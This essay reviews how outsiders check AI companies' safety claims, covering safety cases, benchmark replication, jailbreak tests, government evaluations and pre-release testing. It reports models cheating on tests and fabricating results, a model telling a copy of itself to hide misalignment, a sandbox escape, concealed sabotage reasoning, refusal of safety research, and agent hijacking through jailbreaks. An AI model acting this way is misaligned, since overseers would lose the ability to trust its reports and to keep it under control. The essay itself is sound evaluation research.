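Some of the faults have since become smaller. For example, more companies now publish results. In June 2025, Stein-Perlman noted that Meta had tested Llama 4 for biological and hacking abilities without sharing the results, and that companies beyond the largest few had apparently run no such tests. Two months later, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reported biology abilities that "significantly exceed human expert baselines".

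The tests have also become harder. In its 2026 card for *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, OpenAI replaced the easier virology test it had used for o3 with a version that has several correct choices, and replaced the multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge with an open-ended test. It kept the protocol test.

In September 2026 Anthropic explained its biology verdict on Mythos 5.1 far more fully than companies had explained the verdicts Stein-Perlman criticised, but it still didn't name any result that would have reversed the verdict. Cards from two companies are weak evidence about the whole industry, but little seems to have changed on this point since 2025.

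In 2025 a company could sometimes support a safety claim by pointing to a test on which its model did worse than experts. That argument is disappearing in biology because scores have risen. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026, and the model exceeded all the human expert scores on SecureBio's fixed question sets. Companies now have to rely more on human judgement or on their safeguards, which are harder for readers to check than a score.

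### Three months with one safety case

Stein-Perlman had to piece together each company's argument from scattered remarks. A safety case spares readers this work. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, on the risk of scheming:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth at the level of the best humans and basic situational awareness (roughly, an understanding of what it is and what surrounds it).
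2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore it can't cause severe harm by scheming.

The safety case's conclusion follows from its premises, so a critic has to challenge a premise or the meaning of the terms. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) does both. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method in which reviewers look for "defeaters", doubts that could change the conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone, to avoid groupthink. Two then went through every step of the logic, one branch each, and criticised each other's work. The team also drew up its own list of ways the model could cause harm, weighed the test results and wrote three counter-arguments.

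The terms were vague. DeepMind did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They could not tell whether the case covered the model alone or the model with tools and memory. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has some 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use.

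The first premise depends on the claim that employees under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. DeepMind labelled its evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph with an analogy. As counterexamples, they cited a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million computers, and a 2012 software error that lost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million after 45 minutes of erroneous orders. The Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' own billion-dollar definition of severe harm. Both cases were also accidents, so they don't directly show that a saboteur could do the same. But they do show that a single bad change can get past ordinary controls, which is enough to put the burden of proof back on DeepMind.

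On the second premise, the reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the more important claim that it lacks the abilities in actual use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The case also lacked conditions under which it would expire, even though situational awareness makes a product more useful and DeepMind therefore has good reason to improve it.

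The reviewers listed many of these doubts at their first reading, and members with more experience of AI and safety engineering spotted more of them. The team found the formal weighing of the evidence useful as an exercise, but did not find its output directly useful. An experienced reader can probably find most of the gaps in a published argument in far less than three months.

The reviewers were in contact with DeepMind only to clarify the main claim before they started and to invite comments on a draft near the end, so they never learned whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to release the model or had meant it only as research. They held it to the standard for a release decision, which would be too harsh for a research paper. They also couldn't see any underlying hazard analysis, if one exists, and spent time constructing their own. They write that closer contact would have let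 them reject the case early and ask for the missing documents. They had time for only one round of criticism, and the main text of their review doesn't include a response from DeepMind. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports with access to non-public evidence, which removes some of these obstacles.

Barrett and colleagues also praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and releasing its tests. They worried that criticism might discourage companies from publishing safety cases. The risk is real, because a company that publishes a vague card gives reviewers much less to criticize.

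### False or selected data

Readers can also check whether a company's numbers agree with one another. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, the hacking results in six categories add up to Anthropic's totals of 13 of 23 easy tasks and 4 of 13 medium ones. But Anthropic defined the threshold for the 42 software problems as an average over 10 runs and reported a score from 20 attempts. The card also lists the four network challenges as two easy and two medium, while the results that Stein-Perlman quotes from the next card list one easy and three medium. Both discrepancies may well have innocent explanations, and neither affects a verdict.

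Scores can be consistent with each other and still be invented. McCaslin and colleagues note that Volkswagen manipulated emissions data for its diesel cars and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its medicine Vioxx for five years. They don't accuse any AI company of fraud. Selective reporting is a more ordinary danger because it requires no false statement. A company can test several versions of a model and report the most convenient one, or report only the results obtained with safeguards switched on. AI companies have already tested multiple variants to do well on general capability benchmarks, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that the same could happen with safety tests.

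When details are secret, they propose a statement from a third party who has seen them. This would help with some of these problems, since an outsider who reads the full test logs can confirm the model version, the elicitation and the score. But if the company chooses which logs to hand over, the outsider can't tell whether it ran other tests and left them out.

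## Re-running the tests on released models

To test a released model, outsiders usually pay for access through the developer's API, the interface that lets a program send requests to the model. If the model is open-weight, they can also download its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and run it on their own computers.

Few published results get a second measurement. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 100,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. These figures cover benchmarks of all kinds, so they are only a rough guide to safety tests.

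### The steps of a replication

To replicate a result, an outsider needs the test items, the exact prompts, any tools the model could use, and the scoring rule. The outsider then has to match the model version and its settings, run the test, and compare the scores.

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, downloaded the open-weight model and ran it on its own servers with the settings Z.ai recommends. It used a compressed version because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users. Before relying on any new result, CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's published tests, a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and a mathematics competition (AIME 2026), and reproduced both results. Without this check, a reader couldn't tell whether a low score on a later test came from the model or from a mistake in the setup.

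Small differences in setup can change a score a lot. Z.ai supplies a special prompt for mathematics questions, and CAISI got scores 5–10% lower without it. CAISI warns that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, its budget and the software it wraps around the model. On ExploitBench, a hacking test, CAISI reported a score of 21.4% for GLM-5.2 in its assessment dated 8 July and 24% in a joint publication with the UK's AI Security Institute two weeks later. The joint publication gives no reason for the difference.

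Developers seldom publish the settings an outsider would have to match. Reuel and colleagues looked for basic settings such as temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, and the maximum length of an answer. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the outside parties gave 16.6% of these settings and the developers 0.0%. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposed reporting format, also covers the prompts and whether a test used images or only text.

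Outsiders often can't re-run safety tests because companies withhold the test items, partly to avoid helping attackers and partly because published questions can end up in the training data of later models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's framework 50% for third-party replication because Anthropic promises to release key materials but doesn't require anyone to repeat its results. Outside testers also withhold tests. CAISI keeps its software test PortBench private, so Z.ai can't replicate CAISI's unfavorable result.

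Nobody can exactly repeat a test in which the model searches the live web, because the web will have changed. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that Anthropic has avoided this problem in one evaluation by giving the model a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents.

Model versions change as well, sometimes without much notice. In early 2024 Anthropic compared its new Claude 3 Opus with scores OpenAI had published for the original GPT-4 a year earlier. Lawrence Chan (2024) found in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* that the GPT-4 version then on sale beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where both had scores. Once a company withdraws an old version, outsiders can no longer test it.

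Safeguards outside the model, such as filters that block certain requests, can also make it impossible to match the original conditions. CAISI measured the hacking ability of the American models with these filters off, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% on ExploitBench. Someone with an ordinary account would test the model with the filters on and couldn't expect to get the same figure.

Outside testers also have to tell refusals from technical failures. A draft of *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), based on 400 runs with four models, put Claude's refusal rate at 42%. The runs counted as refusals were capacity failures on Anthropic's servers, and the final version withdraws the figure. If the figure had stayed in, it would have looked like good evidence that Claude's safeguards work.

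Long tests are also expensive. Government testers allow a model 100 million tokens (fragments of words) per attempt at "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Even a small sample of ten attempts can therefore use a billion tokens.

Even the final comparison can be disputed. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helps people plan a biological attack, and divided the work into five stages. It analysed each stage separately, applied a stricter standard of significance because it was making several comparisons, and reported no significant effect. Chan, who did not repeat the experiment, argues that the stages belong to one task and that adding them up gives a significant improvement for people who already have some expertise.

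### Seven cases in a hundred

Suppose a company reports in its system card that a model lied about its work in 3% of test scenarios. An outsider runs 100 scenarios on the released model and sees the behaviour in 7 of them.

If the true rate is 3% and the scenarios are independent, the probability of exactly *k* cases in 100 is C(100, *k*) × 0.03^*k* × 0.97^(100−*k*). The probabilities for zero to six cases add up to about 0.97, so the chance of seven or more is about 0.03. Researchers conventionally treat anything below 0.05 as statistically significant, so the outsider seems to have shown that the company's claim is wrong.

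But the calculation treats the company's 3% as exact. If the company also ran only 100 scenarios and saw three cases, there are ten cases in 200 scenarios. The chance that seven or more of them would fall in the outsider's half is about 0.17, which is unremarkable. The outsider may also have checked other claims. Someone who re-runs 20 such tests on claims that are all true has a 47% chance of getting at least one result as unlikely as this one seemed in the first calculation.

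Finding no cases is also weak evidence. If the true rate is 3%, an outsider will see no cases in 100 scenarios about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). As a rule of thumb, *n* runs without a case are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/*n*. To show that a model does something less than once in 10,000 runs, a tester would need about 30,000 runs without a case. Few outsiders could afford that many runs to test for rare but catastrophic behaviour.

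Larger samples don't help if the scenarios differ. Imagine that the model almost never lies in routine scenarios but does so in 30% of those that put it under pressure. A company with 10% pressured scenarios in its test will measure 3%. An outsider whose 100 scenarios include 23 pressured ones should expect about seven cases from exactly the same model. Both figures are then correct, and neither says how often the model will lie to its users, who bring their own mixture of situations. (A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test.)

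One well-known dispute concerned a capability claim about OpenAI's o3. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that the model had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems built by Epoch AI. When o3 was released the following April, Epoch AI measured about 10%. Chance can't explain such a large gap over hundreds of problems. But Epoch AI had enlarged the problem set, OpenAI may have let the model compute for longer, and the released o3 was a different version from the one OpenAI tested in December. OpenAI's figure may well have been accurate, but it was a misleading guide to the released model.

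### Government tests of Chinese models

Governments have done some of the most thorough testing of released models. CAISI published at least five evaluations of Chinese open-weight models or model families between September 2025 and July 2026, the last jointly with the UK institute.

| Models | Published | Some of the results |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as US frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work |
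| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | December 2025 | Only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind the leading US models |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | Completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts |

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest case of an outside tester replicating a score but disputing the developer's conclusion. CAISI (2026) reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond. DeepSeek's published data suggested that V4 Pro was level with American models released about two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90% and 91% on GPQA-Diamond, but 44% and 60% on the private PortBench.

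DeepSeek may have picked benchmarks that suited its model, or the model's training data may have included public test questions. The scores alone don't show which. CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance, so it couldn't choose them by their results, but another reasonable list might have given a different lag.

Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model for coding and that it ranked between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding. But on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%, and CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. PortBench isn't a standard benchmark, so this contradicts only a broader reading of Z.ai's second claim. However, GLM-5.2 also trailed Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Verified, a standard benchmark, by 75% to 87%.

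All of these are claims about capability. On hacking, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, Z.ai had published no results, so CAISI had nothing to replicate and its own results were mixed:

- None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2.
- The model refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved developing working exploits.
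- It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models and much more often than American ones.

CAISI treats the safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, since anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals altogether.

The Kimi K3 test had the sample-size problem. Moonshot had released the model but not yet its weights, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. The difference is real, even though zero in 41 is compatible with a true rate of about 7%. Kimi K3 also completed the attack on "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a success rate anywhere from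 under 1% to about 45%. That success proves the model can complete the attack, which matters more for safety than the exact rate. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't apply directly to a well-protected company. UK AISI planned to run the same hacking tests on Kimi K3, once its weights were released, that it had already run on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

CAISI's choice of subject is political. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and the Commerce Secretary presented CAISI's first DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI includes American models in these evaluations for comparison and doesn't check the American developers' claims there. Still, several findings favour the Chinese companies. For example, CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper to use than a comparable American model on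 five of seven benchmarks. CAISI also publishes enough about its settings for others to repeat the tests that use public questions.

### Safeguards under attack

Tests of safeguards give the most dramatic numbers. In early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on DeepSeek R1, and the model blocked none of them (Fortune, 2025). By the arithmetic above, the true blocking rate for such prompts was probably below 6%. CAISI later found that the updated R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. The two teams used different prompts but reached much the same conclusion about closely related models.

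The tests of R1 didn't contradict a published safety claim, because the document released with R1 contained no safety evaluations. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the weights locally. Its results therefore don't reflect any filters on DeepSeek's servers or show what users of DeepSeek's own app would see.

A test from November 2026 shows how much a refusal rate depends on how the requests are made. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that Moonshot's newest open-weight model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% when they attacked its safeguards. A company could publish the 0.3% figure in good faith, and outsiders who repeated the direct requests would confirm it, but the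 safeguards would still be nearly worthless against someone who knew how to bypass them.

Moonshot had also claimed to have reduced this model's hacking skills. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The jailbreak result doesn't contradict this claim, since a model can be both less skilled and easy to misuse. An outsider with the weights could try to replicate the 81%, but would also need the version that scored 90.5% to check the reduction. The remaining skill is still considerable, as the previous Kimi model scored only 33%.

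Published success rates for attacks are open to the same doubts as companies' claims about their defences. MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, reviewed the literature to select attacks for its *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) and could not reproduce some of the published rates. Part of the reason is that different criteria for a successful attack can give very different rates for the same answers. An attack might count as successful whenever the model doesn't refuse, or only when its answer gives useful detail. CAISI measures both refusal and detail, and found that the best public jailbreak often made GLM-5.2's answers to hacking requests less detailed.

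### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. For these tests, each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models, which an ordinary customer can't ask for.

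The exercise was checking, in the sense used earlier, rather than replication, because neither company tried to reproduce a number from the other's system card. But it let outsiders see the results of a company's private tests on a competitor's model, which is rare.

OpenAI (2025) had found internally that its reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were generally more robust than its other models. Anthropic found the same in its own tests, where o3 performed best. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that Anthropic also found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more readily with misuse. None of the models appeared seriously misaligned.

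When OpenAI ran its own tests on Claude models, the Claude models and o3 all got perfect scores for keeping a password secret. The Claude models also did slightly better than o3 at following a developer's instructions when a user's requests conflicted with them. OpenAI expected this difference because the people who wrote the test conversations had looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, and an attack tailored to one model tends to work less well on others. MLCommons deals with this problem by excluding from its benchmark any model that helped to create or tune the attacks, but two companies that use their own tests on each other's models can't avoid it.

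The jailbreak test shows why outsiders need to see individual answers. It used 60 forbidden questions with about 20 variations of each, and an automated grader scored the replies. The Claude models scored somewhat worse than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's researchers read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that grader errors caused most of the gap. The grader tended to mark polite redirections as compliance, and the Claude models redirected people more often. If OpenAI had published only the scores, readers would have drawn the wrong conclusion about a competitor, and Anthropic could not have corrected it.

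The models' ranking on factual questions depends on whether one counts correct answers or wrong ones. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time and so made few false statements. In a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more wrong ones.

To test for scheming, OpenAI ran each model 100 times in each of 13 simulated work environments it had designed with Apollo Research. Even with 1,300 runs per model, a model's average can depend on one or two environments in which it behaves very badly, so OpenAI also published the number of environments in which each model never, rarely or often schemed. OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models, even though it had developed nearly all the environments against its own smaller reasoning models.

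It's hard to identify anything that changed because of the exercise. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found mostly matched its existing priorities, and it had already released GPT-5 by the time of publication. The exercise probably helped the tests most, since OpenAI learned where its grader fails.

### Permission to test

Anthropic later revoked OpenAI's access to Claude over a violation of its terms of service, which forbid using Claude to improve competing products, according to TechBriefly. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that this had nothing to do with the joint tests. If a company of OpenAI's size can lose access this way, a university group with a single account is in a weaker position. Safeguard tests consist largely of requests that usage policies forbid, so a developer may be unable to tell an honest tester from an attacker.

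*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to take legal action over good-faith research in the public interest, as long as the researchers follow established practices for disclosing security flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to close their accounts. Researchers need both because losing their accounts would cut off their access to the model, even if the company had promised not to sue.

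The most important condition is about who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic already offered some legal protection but left this decision to their own "sole discretion", so a company could withdraw the protection from a researcher whose results embarrassed it.

Brundage and colleagues use "safe harbour" differently, to mean protection for the company. A developer that finds a violation through an audit, reports it promptly and corrects it could receive a reduced penalty. This might make companies more willing to let auditors in, but it would not protect someone who tests a model without an invitation.

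The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has included a limited version of the protection for testers since July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing a released model and publishing what they find, provided the evaluators meet several conditions, including following the company's procedure for disclosing flaws. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the chapter, and Meta declined. The promise applies to evaluators who receive access under the code, and each company sets the criteria for accepting them, so it may not cover a researcher who just opens an account.

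## Testing by invited evaluators before release

Evaluators invited by the company to test a model before release might affect the decision to release it, unlike people who test it afterwards. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that outside testers' input contributes to its risk judgements and launch decisions, though it ran most of the evaluations itself.

An engagement usually has six steps:

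1. The two sides sign an agreement that sets the scope. METR's agreement with Anthropic is for assessing effects on AI research, and METR made no attempt to assess the alignment of Claude Opus 5.5.
2. The company gives access, usually through its API and sometimes to a version with fewer safeguards.
3. The evaluator runs its tests and questions the company's staff.
4. The evaluator sends the company its draft findings.
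5. The company comments, and the agreement may let it edit or block parts of the text.
6. The company prints a summary in the system card. METR also posts its summaries on its own website, often on release day.

Evaluators can end up reporting their findings to the developer only days before release. METR sent OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, according to METR's Lucas Sato, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. Six days is enough time to correct a system card or postpone a launch, but hardly enough to retrain a model and test it again.

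### Ten business days with Mythos 5.1

METR evaluated Mythos 5.1's ability to automate AI research, for which Anthropic has a threshold. The findings bear on whether the model stays below that threshold, though METR did not set out to verify this. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically, probably because of automation. For the second condition, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

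METR relied mainly on the benchmark scores, questionnaire answers and interview that Anthropic provided. It also had ten days of API access, with the model's reasoning visible, and used it to run a few tests of its own.

| Task | What the model has to do | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget NanoGPT Speedrun | Make the training of a small language model faster, within set limits | Markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 |
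| Sunlight | Carry out open-ended research and write a report | Below expert level |
| Language Model Conceptual Argumentation | Reason about conceptual arguments | Below expert level |

Mythos 5.1 did best on the task with a clear, continuous score and worst on the two that need judgement. METR thinks real AI research depends heavily on judgement, because feedback is often scarce and expensive. It concluded that the model probably can't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, but probably does speed up researchers noticeably.

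Readers can follow most, but not all, of this argument. METR suspected that Anthropic might have trained the model on tasks similar to the speedrun, in which case the score overstates its general ability. In a footnote, METR says that other information, which it could not disclose, made it more confident about the upper limit of the model's abilities. A claim that the model lacks an ability depends on that limit, so METR had to withhold some of its most relevant evidence.

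METR and Anthropic did not agree on everything. Anthropic's summary describes the model's effect on the pace of AI research as in line with current trends and METR's findings as consistent with that. But METR had found the speedrun result consistent with an above-trend increase in some abilities relevant to AI research. Both statements can be true, since one concerns particular abilities and the other the overall pace, but someone who read only the summary would miss METR's warning. METR was also more sceptical than Anthropic's staff about an earlier model, Mythos Preview. In a survey, the staff had reported that it made them about four times as productive, and METR suspected that this was too high. (Anthropic itself had put the effect on overall progress at less than double.)

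Neither disagreement changed the release, and Anthropic printed both in the card. Anthropic says it based its verdict on two findings: its staff had used the model extensively and didn't think it could replace them, and its capability index and internal measures showed no dramatic acceleration. METR's work was not one of them, so Anthropic would presumably have reached the same verdict without it.

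METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.1 was still much fuller than its evaluation of Mythos 5. Before Mythos 5 was released in June, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on its abilities. METR couldn't establish a limit because the model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved. METR relied instead on the long-term trend and a little information from Anthropic, and wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information. It got more information for Mythos 5.1, but its conclusion about projects lasting several weeks stayed almost word for word the same.

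METR judged the early version of Mythos 5.2 it tested to be a "substantial step" above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify. It again based this mainly on the speedrun and on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Over these three engagements in 2026, the models improved and METR's tasks revealed less about their limits, so METR relied more on the company whose models it was assessing.

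### OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5

METR had encountered this dependence a year earlier and tried to make it explicit. An evaluator that sees a low score needs to know whether the model was trying. If it reads the model's reasoning to find out, it also needs to know whether the developer trained the model to make that reasoning look harmless, which tests through an API can't establish.

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes two new methods that METR used to evaluate GPT-5. First, METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning. The review suggested that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, but it also found many cases of cheating. Second, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist". OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the measured abilities and the review of the reasoning were not misleading.

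An assurance still requires outsiders to trust the company, but it is more useful than silence because it is specific and because a company risks more by giving a false assurance than by saying nothing. The exact wording matters, though, and the public doesn't have all of it. According to Sato, the published report left out some of the checklist's details and specific language, longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report. Sato added that none of these omissions affected METR's conclusions.

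METR concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create serious risks by automating AI research or by letting a model copy itself and operate on its own. It based its next evaluation, in November 2025, on that conclusion. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, to be a low-risk incremental improvement, with no critical changes in its architecture or in the incentives its training created. An outsider can't observe the architecture or the incentives through an API. In the full report, METR acknowledges that many of its robustness checks rely on specific assurances from OpenAI. Both evaluations supported release, so they don't show what OpenAI would have done with an unfavourable result.

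### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheating problem

METR (2026) couldn't produce a reliable score for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of summer 2026, despite having unusually good access. METR received the final version, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software and updated answers to a questionnaire.

METR set out to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of software task at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is the estimated time a human expert would need. The estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had been 2 hours 42 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its standard setup, and its result depends almost entirely on how one counts these attempts. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it hid code in its intermediate submissions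 to find out how the task would be marked.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

None of the three rules works well. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can underestimate its ability. Leaving out these attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative. METR considered none of the numbers robust. It added that the rate of cheating also depends on the prompts and the wording of the tasks, so part of the problem may lie in the test.

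Other models besides GPT-5.6 Sol also try to cheat in tests. UK AISI analysed its cyber tests and found that every model tried to cheat some of the time. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones, which suggests that a developer's training methods affect cheating more than the model's ability does.

METR gave a verdict anyway, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. It did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it reached the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the model doesn't reach "High", the threshold below Critical. METR's published summary doesn't address the High threshold, so it doesn't confirm OpenAI's claim.

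OpenAI told METR about internal incidents of misbehaviour, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared these incidents, because this suggests that the company would also catch something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection.

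This reasoning is defensible, but it means that neither a high nor a low rate of misbehaviour would settle whether the model is safe. METR concedes that a traditional pre-release evaluation can't resolve the question, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

OpenAI's card already acknowledged that the model cheated and fabricated research results, as R&D World reported, but the public learned from METR's evaluation how badly this could distort a measurement. The US government's request, not METR's findings, delayed the public release, and OpenAI objected to such a process becoming the long-term default.

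### Which findings changed something

Apollo Research made the best-known objection to a release in spring 2025, after testing an early version of Claude Opus 4 for scheming. It found so much deception that it advised Anthropic against deploying that version, either publicly or internally. Anthropic published the advice in the Claude 4 system card in May 2025, explaining that the early version had been too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever set up the system and that the company had since largely fixed the problem.

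Anthropic therefore released a different model from the one Apollo had objected to. Apollo does not deserve all the credit for the fix, because Anthropic had found a similar problem in its own tests. Anthropic also relied on its own tests to show that the fix had worked, so the public did not learn whether Apollo would have approved the final version.

Findings about safeguards have more often led to quick changes. In September 2025, OpenAI described its work with the two government institutes in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*. CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An outsider who combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent could take control of the systems the agent had access to in that session. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business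 day of the report. CAISI had received early access to the product, but it found the flaws in the released version. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent's and GPT-5's protections against biological misuse, and some of these reports led to fixes.

Companies probably respond faster to a particular hole in a filter because they can close it and still release the model on time. If an evaluator says that the model itself is too capable or too deceptive, the developer may have to retrain it, add safeguards or delay the launch, and it can dispute the finding more easily. SecureBio's pre-release test of GPT-5.5, on which the model beat every human expert score, changed no rating because OpenAI was already treating its leading models as "High" in biology.

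Several findings changed only the text of a card. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox (the closed environment it was supposed to work in) and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and reported it "for transparency". Anthropic also had to correct the Mythos Preview card the day after publication, because its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside evaluator, did not reflect the latest version of Eleos's report.

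UK AISI has also tested whether models would sabotage safety research if an AI company used them as research assistants. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. They found no confirmed sabotage, but the pre-release Opus model often refused to help with safety research.

The results for Mythos Preview were more worrying. In some tests, UK AISI gave models a work history that already contained reasoning about sabotage. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, it reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless. The figure was 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. These percentages cover only cases where a model continued the sabotage, so they don't measure how often it did so. UK AISI did not know the cause of the mismatch and called for further investigation.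 There is no public sign that either study changed a release.

Government testing can also stop temporarily. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after AI agents took unsanctioned action during one of them, an incident it reported in August 2026. By 1 October it had tightened its controls enough to resume most of its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause came at a bad time because Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September.

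### Models that suspect a test

Even with longer access and better tests, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, describes two ways it can mislead an evaluator. The model can deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, or it can act safer and more cooperative than it is. The first possibility casts doubt on claims that a model lacks an ability, and the second casts doubt on claims about its alignment.

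In at least some evaluations, recent models suspect most of the time that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AISI, reports that in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

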